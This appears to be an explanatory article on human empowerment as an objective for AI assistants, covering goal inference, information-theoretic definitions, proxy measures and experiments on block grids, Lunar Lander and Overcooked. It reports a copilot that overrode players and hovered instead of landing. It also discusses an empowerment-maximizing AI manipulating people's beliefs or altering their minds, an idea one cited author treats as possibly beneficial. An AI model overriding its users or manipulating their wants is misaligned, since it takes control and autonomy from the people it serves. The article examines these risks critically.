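# Human empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and the values it builds in

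## Helping people without guessing what they want

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants, whether robots in a house or software that acts on someone's behalf. An assistant with this objective tries to increase the range of outcomes a person could bring about, without trying to work out which ones the person wants, and leaves the choice among them to the person. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the underlying measure as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots acting for themselves. Machine-learning researchers later trained one agent to raise the measure for another. Supporters call the objective goal-agnostic because it uses no information about what a particular person wants, but it may still favor some ways of living over others.

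### Goal inference

The main alternative to empowerment is goal inference, in which an assistant estimates what a person wants from their behaviour and acts on the estimate. Suppose a household robot sees someone come into the kitchen. Its designers have programmed it to assume that the person wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability, and that someone who wants coffee opens the left-hand cupboard nine times in ten, while someone who wants tea opens it one time in ten. When the person opens that cupboard, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of coffee from 0.5 to 0.9, and fills the coffee machine.

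*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which also uses coffee as an example, gave this kind of assistance its standard mathematical form. It describes a game between a human and a robot that researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward. The human knows what that reward depends on, while the robot starts with only a prior over goals, an assumed probability for each thing the human might want, and updates it as the human acts. The paper includes a proof that the best pair of strategies needs only the current situation and the robot's current probabilities, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

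The assistance game was designed to fix two flaws in an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from observed behaviour. The easier flaw to fix is that a robot that simply adopted the inferred reward would try to get coffee for itself. The harder one is that the technique assumes people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, when efficient actions often teach the robot little. Someone who wants the robot's help tomorrow should take a detour today to show it where the spare coffee is. Because the human and the robot share a reward in an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask questions.

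According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments with these games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. The paper's own environment has roughly 10^400.

### What goes wrong with guessing

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) summarizes the usual objection to goal inference, which is that people may act suboptimally with respect to their stated goals, may not know their goals, or may have preferences that change. Each of these problems violates a different assumption of goal inference, and some violations are more serious than others.

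A robot that infers people's goals from their behaviour can be misled when they act against those goals. Random slips, such as the person in the kitchen opening the wrong cupboard while half asleep, do little harm because designers can allow for them by modelling people as choosing good actions more often than bad ones. Habits are a bigger problem. If someone has resolved to give up coffee but still reaches for it every morning and regrets it by ten, the robot will keep seeing evidence that they want to drink it, and more observation will only make its wrong estimate more confident.

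Assistance games have a deeper problem with people who don't know what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines an assistance game as one in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. A person who can't decide between two cupboards has no such objective to reveal. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give as one of their main reasons for leaving the framework that it requires a true utility function that an observer can identify.

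Changing goals look more tractable, because better modelling can address at least part of the problem. The 2016 definition treats the human's reward parameters as fixed, so a robot that had made someone coffee every morning for a year would keep making it after they switched to tea. But *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version played over many rounds in which the human's private preferences are indexed by time, so they can change.

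*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds that goal inference fails when the person's true goal isn't among the robot's candidates. If someone comes into the kitchen for an aspirin and the robot is considering only coffee and tea, it will keep shifting probability between those two however long it watches. In the paper's simulations, however, goal inference did better than empowerment when the list of candidates was short and contained the true goal. The case for dropping goal inference therefore depends on how often designers can write such a list, and I would be surprised if they often could for a general assistant in somebody's home.

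### Widening the options instead

Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to walk down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, or it could move the objects and let them walk. The robot needs to know the person's destination to carry them but not to clear the hallway, and clearing it lets them act for themselves. In the kitchen, a robot taking the second approach would unlock the cupboards, fill the kettle and clear the counter, so that coffee, tea and aspirin are all easier to get, though the person would still have to make the drink. This approach had a similar drawback in the simulations, where people reached their goals more slowly when they did reach them.

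Such a robot still needs to know a lot about people. Heitzig and Potham's framework requires a model of how humans would behave given various possible goals, and of what their actions would cause, but it includes no belief about which goal a given person has.

Besides convenience for engineers, another motive is to avoid paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Du and colleagues want assistance that preserves a person's autonomy, and they worry about the line between helping people with hard tasks and doing the tasks for them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the analogy of a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter and doesn't prescribe the best outcome. The analogy is odd in an argument against paternalism, a word derived from the Latin for "father", because parents also decide which options a child is ready for.

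Another reason to avoid guessing what people want is that their values change over time. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a powerful AI does not need a detailed model of human values, and that building one in could do great damage. He thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to drift, so an AI that fixed today's values in place could make a mistake permanent. One reader replied beneath the essay that those same values determine whether the future is worth having, and that people care a great deal about how they drift. Leaving values out of the objective avoids freezing them but does not protect them.

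Heitzig and Potham start from a different danger, that automated decisions will gradually strip people of power. They hope that an AI explicitly tasked with maintaining human power would also accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, without a separate rule for each. Their working hypothesis is that an approach that assumes nothing about people's goals is sufficient.

### Doors, rooms and bits

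In this measure, a state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the person can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of each action. People have policies in this sense too, mostly as habits. The measure counts what a person could bring about within a set time, called the horizon.

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and she is equally likely to take any of them. An observer who learns which door she took also learns which room she is in. Identifying the room would otherwise take two yes-or-no questions, so her choice of door carries 2 bits of information about where she ends up (log₂ 4 = 2). With eight doors and eight rooms, it would carry 3 bits.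 Information theorists call this quantity mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing (here, the action) reduces uncertainty about another (the later state).

Open doors add to a person's empowerment only if they give her more control over where she ends up. If every door opened onto a room picked at random, knowing her choice would not help the observer predict which room she reached, and her empowerment would be 0 bits. Du and colleagues describe a case with four doors, where one is too small for the person and another leads to the same place as a third. Opening all four gives her 1 bit, the same as opening just two that she can use and that lead to different places.

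Now suppose all four doors work, but she takes the first one every day. Her action is always predictable, so it carries no information, even though she could have chosen another door. Researchers therefore use two measures. Empowerment is the most information her actions could carry about later states, across all the ways she could act, and it is still 2 bits here. Effective empowerment is the information her actions carry given how she actually behaves, which is zero.

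Lengthening the horizon changes the count. If each of the four rooms has two further doors to new rooms, she can reach eight states in two steps, which gives 3 bits. The count depends just as much on the state description, the list of features that determines whether two futures count as different. If it records only which room she is in, then a room with her friends in it and the same room empty are one state.

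The count also doesn't depend on how much a room matters to her, so a room with her family in it adds as much as a room with a mop in it. Klyubin and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of using information theory, because a measure that does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states is universal.

### Two kinds of neutrality

An objective that ignores what options mean to people and uses no information about their goals can still favour some lives over others, because some lives offer more options. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate their idea with money, status and power, and suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do should pursue more of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the opposite case: a family that has a child loses many of its options for travel, but nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way of having children.

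Political philosophers met the same ambiguity in arguments about the state. *Liberal Neutrality* records that they regularly separate neutrality in the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its consequences. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any way of life. Neutrality of effect means not in fact making some ways of life easier or more common than others. A council that builds a motorway purely to relieve congestion may be neutral in aim, and it still makes life easier for people who drive. (John Rawls's theory of justice drew an objection of much this form.)

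Designers who leave personal goals out of an assistant's objective can fairly claim that they do not aim to favor some people's goals over others. This claim is about the designers' intentions, so it also covers their choice of time horizon and state description. Benefiting people equally whatever their goals is a much more demanding standard. Hardly any policy fully meets it, and an assistant that inferred people's goals would not either. The important questions are therefore who benefits, by how much, and through what mechanism.

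### Three separate claims

Critics of empowerment may mean that the measure scores some lives higher than others, that an assistant would steer people towards the high-scoring lives, or that it would change people to fit those lives. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the next.

Once someone has fixed the state description and the horizon, it is possible to calculate whether the measure scores some lives higher than others. It can do so even if no assistant exists.

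How much an assistant steers people depends on what it can do and what else its designers reward. Software that manages a family's money and advises on its plans might discourage someone from having children, but a robot that can only move crates in a hallway cannot, whatever the empowerment calculation implies about parents. Designers can also weaken the effect. Du and colleagues add empowerment to an ordinary reward with an adjustable weight, and a small weight gives it little influence over what the assistant does.

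An AI could raise people's scores by changing what they believe or want. Cannell concedes that an AI maximizing human empowerment would find it easy to influence people with "some clever words" and might eventually seek to alter their minds, though he expects such changes to serve their long-term interests. A reader asked how the formula would score an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone differently from one that spends the day brainwashing them into gathering the resources themselves. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans would do better to produce the wealth itself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) favours managing human power as a possibly safer alternative to maximizing a reward. It lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the potential side effects and leaves open whether such manipulation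 would be undesirable.

The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. Even true information can change what a person wants. If the essay is right, telling an AI to empower people does not settle which ways of influencing them are acceptable.

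The definitions show how an assistant could have an incentive to change the woman's tastes. Empowerment at a single moment ignores her tastes, since it counts every option open to her, including those she would never take. But an assistant that plans years ahead also gains or loses depending on which situations she later chooses to enter, and those choices depend on her tastes. So far this is only a theoretical argument about incentives. The assistants that Du and colleagues and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describe moved blocks, steadied a simulated spacecraft and passed onions around a virtual kitchen, and none of those tasks gave them a means of changing what anybody wanted.

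## How a person's power over the future is measured

*Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) measures a person's power by the most information that could pass from her actions to her later perceptions. The método comes from telecommunications, where an engineer can rate a telephone line by how much of what a caller puts in at one end a listener can recover at the other. Klyubin and colleagues treat whatever lies between a person's actions and her later perceptions as such a line. They don't simply count the things she can do, because different actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

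### The 2005 definition

Let A stand for what the person does over the next n steps, and S for the state she is in afterwards. An observer who hasn't seen her act is uncertain about S. Entropy, written H, measures that uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of each state s. Once the observer learns what she did, some uncertainty, H(S | A), may remain because of chance. The difference is the mutual information between her actions and the later state:

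I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

This value depends on how often she takes each action. To remove that dependence, Klyubin and colleagues take the highest value over every way of dividing probability p(a) among her actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey of the field, *Empowerment – an Introduction*, that this capacity depends on what an agent could do to its world. They add that even an agent seeking empowerment will not normally act in the way that attains the maximum.

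The formula is simpler in a world without chance. Each action leads to exactly one state, so knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the state, and H(S | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S), which occurs when all the reachable states are equally likely. If there are N reachable states, empowerment is log₂ N, regardless of how many actions lead to each one.

In the hall with four doors and four rooms, this gives 2 bits. If two of the doors open onto the same room, she can reach only three rooms, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Her choices would carry that much if she took each door to the shared room a sixth of the time and each of the other two doors a third of the time. If she took all four doors equally often, she would enter the shared room half the time, and her choices would carry only 1.5 bits.

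Chance lowers her empowerment further. Suppose all four rooms are separate again, but each door leads to its own room only seven times in ten and to each of the other three rooms one time in ten. She can still reach every room, and an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, but learning which door she took still leaves 1.36 bits. Her empowerment is the difference, 0.64 bits, which is less than the 1 bit that two reliable doors would give her.

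In lopsided cases the best mix of actions isn't obvious, and researchers usually find it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In the hall with a shared room, the algorithm starts by giving each door a probability of one quarter. It then computes how much each door's result differs from the average result, which is 2 bits for a door with its own room and 1 bit for a door in the shared pair. It multiplies each probability by 2 to that power (4 or 2) and rescales them to add up to one. This gives the probabilities above, a third for each door with its own room and a sixth for each door in the shared pair. One round is enough here, but noisier cases take many.

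### What the number depends on

Salge and colleagues reproduce the best-known example, a ten-by-ten maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put at each step. Over a horizon of five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where it can reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most central, where it can reach about 46.

The score depends on the horizon. At one step, an agent locked in a small room may score the same as one in an open field. At a hundred steps, an agent can reach all 100 squares from any starting square, so every square scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The measure then gives no reason to prefer one position over another, a situation the survey calls the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods."

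The state description matters as much. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which differ only if the feel of the hand counts as well as the visible page. Their solution was to count only differences that the agent itself perceives. This works less well for an assistant, because its designers have to decide on somebody else's behalf which differences count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes that choice explicit in its formula, using a matrix that selects the features of the future an agent seeks to control.

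An experiment that the survey also reproduces shows how much the choice of state description can affect measured empowerment. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle that it can push. When the description leaves out the box's position, every square has the same empowerment. When the description includes it, the squares near the box score higher even though the agent has gained no new abilities, because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If the box can't be moved, the squares around it score lower under either description, because it only blocks the agent's way.

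*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) works out a more extreme case. Its version of empowerment covers the whole sequence of states and lets the person react as she goes along, whereas the original definition has her choose all her actions in advance. An assistant can offer her one of two things for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches, of which she can flip one or none at each step. She therefore has eight options at each of the three steps, which gives 9 bits. The second is free movement to any of four places she might want to go. She can arrive at one of them at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 13 possible histories and gives 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will give her the board and block her way to all four places,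 even though the switches do nothing she could want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this example to make a point, and real assistants seldom face such a choice. But the gap grows with each added switch and step, and they argue that real environments contain far more detail than anyone cares about. For example, a person who wants a clean room doesn't care where each particle of dust lies.

### Why exact calculation fails in large worlds

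An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. If the world involves no chance, a program can avoid checking most of these sequences by counting the states the agent can reach. Otherwise, it needs the probability of every end state for every sequence. The number of states also grows quickly, and thirty on-or-off features produce more than a billion.

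Empowerment can be infinite when quantities such as position and speed are continuous, and faster computers can't solve this problem. A real number has endless digits, so a person who could set and read a dial with perfect precision could store unlimited information in its position. Noise keeps the capacity of a physical dial finite, but a simulation has no natural noise level, so the modeller has to choose one.

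Salge and colleagues describe three ways to approximate the continuous case. The crudest divides each quantity into bins and treats each bin as a state, which can create artificial differences. Suppose a program rounds positions to whole numbers and an agent moves 0.2 at a time. The agent can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, even though the positions are otherwise alike. Another method estimates the capacity by randomly sampling the outcomes of each action sequence. The applications the survey covers were too slow to use on a robot.

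The fastest method assumes that actions have roughly linear effects and that the noise follows a bell curve. For a single quantity, the capacity is then

½ log₂(1 + P / N)

where P is the variance that the person's actions can produce and N is the variance of the noise. With several quantities, a procedure called water-filling divides a limited amount of action among them to get the highest total. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* still uses this recipe. Its weak point is that P and N are both assumptions. When the noise is already small, a modeller who assumes a hundredth of it adds about 3.3 bits to everyone's score without changing anybody's situation.

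Assistants face two further obstacles in calculating a person's empowerment. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) notes that calculating another agent's empowerment requires knowing its available actions and having a simulator of its world, so watching the agent isn't enough. Du and colleagues wanted to train an assistant while a real person was using it, and they judged the existing approximations too slow for that. Researchers who build assistants have therefore mostly optimized something easier to calculate.

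### Counting states, and their entropy

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three substitutes, which they call measures of choice. Each applies to a "leader", the agent the assistant is supposed to help, and depends on how the leader actually behaves.

Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps. It is easy to understand but impractical in large worlds, and a state she reaches once in a million tries counts as much as one she reaches every time.

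Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, H(S). It cannot exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and it equals that logarithm when all the states are equally likely. A program can estimate it from observation alone. However, it leaves out H(S | A), the term that mutual information subtracts to remove the effect of chance. In the hall with dark passages, a woman who takes the doors equally often has 2 bits of entropic choice, although her actions control only 0.64 bits. She would still have 2 bits if every door opened onto a random room. An assistant trained on entropic choice is therefore rewarded as much for making the leader's life unpredictable as for giving her control over it.

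Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent one version of this problem. They compute the entropy given the assistant's own actions, so the assistant can't raise the score by acting randomly, although randomness from other sources can still raise it.

Immediate choice is a further simplification. It covers one step and assumes that no two actions lead to the same state, which leaves only the entropy of the leader's next action. It therefore measures how evenly she spreads her choices, without taking the rooms into account, so a person undecided between four doors scores higher than one who knows where she is going.

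On a simple grid with a leader moving at random, all three measures gave low values in a dead end and higher values away from the walls. This agreement is mildly reassuring, since one would expect the measures to agree in such a simple setting.

### Variance rewards distance

Du and colleagues used two stand-ins for empowerment. For their grid of movable blocks, they sampled 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, where a state includes the positions of both the person and the blocks. This stays close to the original definition. For the simulated spacecraft, whose position is continuous, counting end states made no sense, so they simulated random actions and measured the variance of the end states, or how widely they scatter around their average.

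Two people can have equal empowerment but very different variance, and adding options can raise empowerment while lowering variance. Suppose one person can end up at either −1 or +1 on a line, and another at either −10 or +10. Without noise, each has two options and 1 bit of empowerment. If all end points are equally likely, the first person's variance is 1 and the second's is 100. If the first person can also stop at −0.5, 0 and +0.5, her empowerment rises to 2.32 bits, but her variance falls to 0.5. An assistant that maximizes variance would therefore choose to give a person two destinations far apart rather than five close together.

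The proxy pools all the features of the end state into one figure, so the choice of units also affects how much each feature counts. For example, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the variance of a distance by 10,000. This would not affect the ranking if distance were the only feature.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is coarse. It assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the person's actions. In the bell-curve formula, capacity rises with variance when the noise is fixed, so the two measures rank situations the same way along a single dimension, but capacity grows far more slowly. If the noise has a variance of 1, raising the variance of the outcomes from 1 to 100 raises the capacity from 0.5 bits to 3.3. Du and colleagues also compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a swinging pendulum, and both were highest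 when the pendulum stood upright. They left a more rigorous study for later.

### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also uses mutual information, but calculates it from the person's actual behaviour, one action at a time, instead of taking the maximum. The method picks the delay before the later state at random instead of fixing it, with longer delays less likely. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the probabilities fall. The average delay is about ten steps when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when it is 0.99.

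The full objective adds these values up over time:

Effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the situation she is in, and s⁺ is the randomly chosen later state. The same γ gives less weight to later moments. The sum gives an assistant a reason to help someone now if that puts her in a situation where her actions will matter more later. The totals aren't comparable with the earlier figures, because a steady 2 bits at every step adds up to 20 when γ is 0.9. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging over the situations an agent visits.

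*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also describes the measure geometrically. With three possible future states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. A door that always leads to the same room is a corner, and a door that leads to a random room is the centre. Joining the points for all of a person's actions makes a shape, and she has more power when the shape is bigger. An assistant that moves an obstacle out of her way enlarges the shape.

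The picture fits empowerment better than it fits effective empowerment. The paper equates mutual information with the distance from the average point to the furthest one, but by its own definition mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The two are equal only if she takes each action as often as she would to maximize mutual information. Suppose she has four doors, each reliably leading to a different place, and she takes one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The furthest distance is 6.6 bits, while the average, which the objective rewards, is 0.24 bits.

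The method estimates these values by training neural networks to distinguish the future that followed a given moment from futures drawn from elsewhere in the data. One score takes the person's action into account and another leaves it out, and the difference between them estimates how much the action mattered. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats the remaining errors as constants that wouldn't affect which assistant behaviour is best.

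Song and colleagues, who adapted the technique to measure how much language-model agents influence their own futures, are more cautious. In their derivation, the errors vary with the situation and the action, and may not cancel. Still, in two small games where they could also compute effective empowerment directly, the rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Counting states doesn't work with text, because two differently worded descriptions of the same position would count as different states, so they needed a learned estimator.

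### What habit does to the score

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A | S), the uncertainty about her action minus the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the result. Effective empowerment at any moment therefore can't exceed H(A), the variability of her actions in that situation, so the woman who always takes the first door scores zero. Varying her actions only between situations doesn't raise her score. If she always has coffee at breakfast and tea at four, she scores zero at both times.

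The table shows the measures for a single choice in the hall, calculated one step ahead. In the first four rows, she takes each door equally often.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Discrete choice (states) | Entropic choice (bits) | Immediate choice (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, four rooms | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two doors share a room | 1.58 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
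| Dark passages | 0.64 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Every door opens onto a random room | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four doors, always takes the first | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that their leader chooses better actions more often but never rules any out, which excludes the person in the last row. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes the same assumption when it relates its measure to the rewards people obtain, but it defines the measure itself for any behaviour, including that person's.

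Whether someone counts as predictable also depends on the state description. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person who always takes the same action for a given goal generates no information once the observer knows the goal. Suppose the woman has one of four errands each day, all equally likely, and each requires a different door. Her choices look varied and she scores 2 bits if the description leaves out the errand, but the same behaviour scores zero if the errand is included. A household robot that could read her shopping list might therefore compute a lower score than one that couldn't.

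It also helps that effective empowerment depends on what she actually does. The board of switches adds nothing to it if she never touches them, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents its objective as a way to help people reach the states they want, rather than every possible state. But a fire escape also gets almost no weight, because she is unlikely to use it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran simulations that suggest how often the two measures rank different situations highest. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In each situation, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, wanted one outcome chosen at random, and always took the best action for it. On average, her actions carried 0.497 bits out of a possible 0.585. The situation with the most empowerment was also the one where her actions carried the most information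 in 57.8% of the environments, compared with the 2% expected by chance. Even when the top situations differed, the measures were usually close, since the situation with the most realized information ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call these conditions favourable because every outcome was something the person might want. She also wanted something new each time, so the simulations don't cover people with settled habits, for whom the two measures differ most.

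## Assistants trained to empower people, and what the tests showed

Researchers have tested assistants trained to empower people on grids of blocks, in video games and on short programming exercises. Most of these tests used a program in place of a person. Only two of the five main projects involved real users, 38 people in all. The four projects from before 2025 are out of date because methods on both sides of the argument have since changed, but they include the best-known failure of the idea, a copilot that prevented people from landing.

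### Blocks on a grid

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics with empowerment. Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. Such rules are hard to program because the robot would have to understand words like "harm". Salge and Polani wanted it to calculate three quantities instead. The person's empowerment stands in for her safety, since someone who is injured or trapped can do less. The influence of her actions on the robot stands in for obedience, and the robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation. Du and colleagues regarded this as a conceptual proposal, and in 2020 they set out to show that an assistant could help a person by raising her empowerment.

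Du and colleagues first tested the assistant in a simulation. A person heads straight for a goal on a grid, but blocks she can't move are in her way. The assistant sees her and the blocks but not the goal, and it can push a block into any free adjacent square. In one set-up she starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in another in the centre with a block on each side. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. They compared empowerment with several versions of goal inference and with an assistant that knew the goal. They left failures out of the average number of steps.

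| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
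| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Empowerment never failed, but from the centre it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a good short list. Goal inference failed when the assistant was unsure of the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The simulated person then stopped beside the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more, and neither moved until time ran out.

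This counts less against goal inference than the 50% suggests. When every square was a candidate, the list included the true goal, so the list was not the problem. A person who walks up to a block and stands still gives good evidence that she wants the square underneath, and an assistant with a better model of her could have used it. The blog post *empowerment assistance* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of deliberate signalling, in which a person shut in by blocks moves up to show that she wants to reach the upper right, and the assistant clears the way. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would also have freed the person standing at the block, since moving it gives her more places to go, and they suggest combining the two methods.

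### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues ran their second test with real users, who played the computer game Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very difficult. The researchers added a copilot, a program that shares the controls and changes the player's input only when it rates her action as clearly worse than the best one available. The copilot was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward. It wasn't given the flags' location, but it kept a record of the player's last 20 actions.

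Every copilot received a reward for landing at the flags. The empowerment copilot also received a small bonus, based on the variance proxy, for keeping the craft in positions from which ten random flights would end far apart. Du and colleagues tried weights on this bonus from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best.

The copilot earned points whenever the craft reached the flags, so its training did include the player's goal. Du and colleagues also note that such a copilot will implicitly try to work out the goal from the player's inputs. They tested whether adding a small reward for empowerment improves a copilot that is already rewarded for landing.

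The empowerment bonus helped simulated pilots most when they were erratic. A pilot that took a wrong action three times in ten landed 11.6% of the time alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that mostly repeated its previous action, which landed 38.4% of the time without it and 37.3% with it.

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people. Each practised for 25 rounds and played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between players so that practice wouldn't favour whichever copilot came second. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

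The survey results were weaker. On a seven-point scale, participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also scored it higher for leaving them in control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They commented that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the left and right thrusters. Most could still use the extra stability to reach the flags. Du and colleagues wanted to preserve people's autonomy, but their clearest evidence is that people landed more often.

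### The copilot that hovered

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Their paper lists this as a limitation, noting that a copilot that mainly optimizes empowerment can prevent landing altogether. This is unsurprising given the proxy, because a craft on the ground has few places left to go compared with one in the air. Landing, the player's goal, is therefore one of her lowest-scoring options.

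In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a reader cited the result as empirical evidence that people do not always want as much empowerment as possible. Cannell replied that nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings, and that this copilot helped people at others. He also thought the game was too short for people to learn much about reality from it. Hovering maximizes empowerment only over the next few moments. If the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and she could continue her mission for years after landing, then a copilot that looked far enough ahead would bring her down safely.

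The reader didn't accept that this was just a matter of settings. Cannell's essay treats human empowerment as something an AI could safely maximize, but here giving it more weight made the assistant worse. The reader added that the horizon is hard to choose, because a short one makes the assistant hover and a very long one makes it discourage all spending.

Cannell's point about the horizon is fair, and Du and colleagues did not test a version with scarce fuel or a life after landing. But the settings that worked give his case little support, because empowerment had a weight of one thousandth and a separate reward gave the copilot an incentive to land. His argument also assumes that landing leads to more options later. A longer horizon would help a pilot who has a mission after landing, but it might not help one who wants to stop flying.

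### Learning the measure from experience

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) rewarded an assistant for the choices open to a simulated leader. The assistant learned to open a door for the leader. On another small grid, an assistant that looked only a few steps ahead kept a tunnel blocked, while one that looked further ahead let the leader through. In a game of tag, the assistant learned to protect the leader from other agents that were chasing it. Some of these assistants did as well as, or better than, ones the researchers had trained explicitly to cooperate. The tunnel result gives Cannell some support, since looking further ahead fixed a problem that a short horizon had caused, though in a world of only a few squares.

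*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* went back to the blocks in 2024 and added more of them. The person and the assistant act together for a while, and the program uses the record to update the neural networks that estimate effective empowerment. The assistant's reward is roughly

log₂ [ P(later state | situation, her action) / P(later state | situation) ]

The assistant earns 2 bits of reward if her action made the state she later reached four times as likely as it would otherwise have been, and loses reward if her action made that state less likely. After each update, the two act together again, so the assistant learns to create situations where her actions affect what happens later.

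An assistant that took the most immediately empowering action at each step did far worse than one that planned about ten steps ahead (γ = 0.9).

With two blocks on the grid, this method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually matched it. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned significantly more reward, and Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference also failed on the harder grids.

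The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The "human" cook was a program that had learned by imitation. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Goal inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
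| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random assistant is a more useful comparison than goal inference, which barely beat it in the first kitchen and lost to it in the other two. The empowering assistant raised the score by 21%, 40% and 32% over the random one, which is a real improvement over a weak baseline. Goal inference has also become more capable since then. As *empowerment assistance* notes, AssistanceZero scaled it up to the building game Minecraft in 2025, but these comparisons don't include AssistanceZero.

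In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* interprets this as following the human's lead. An assistant aiming only to finish the next dish might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

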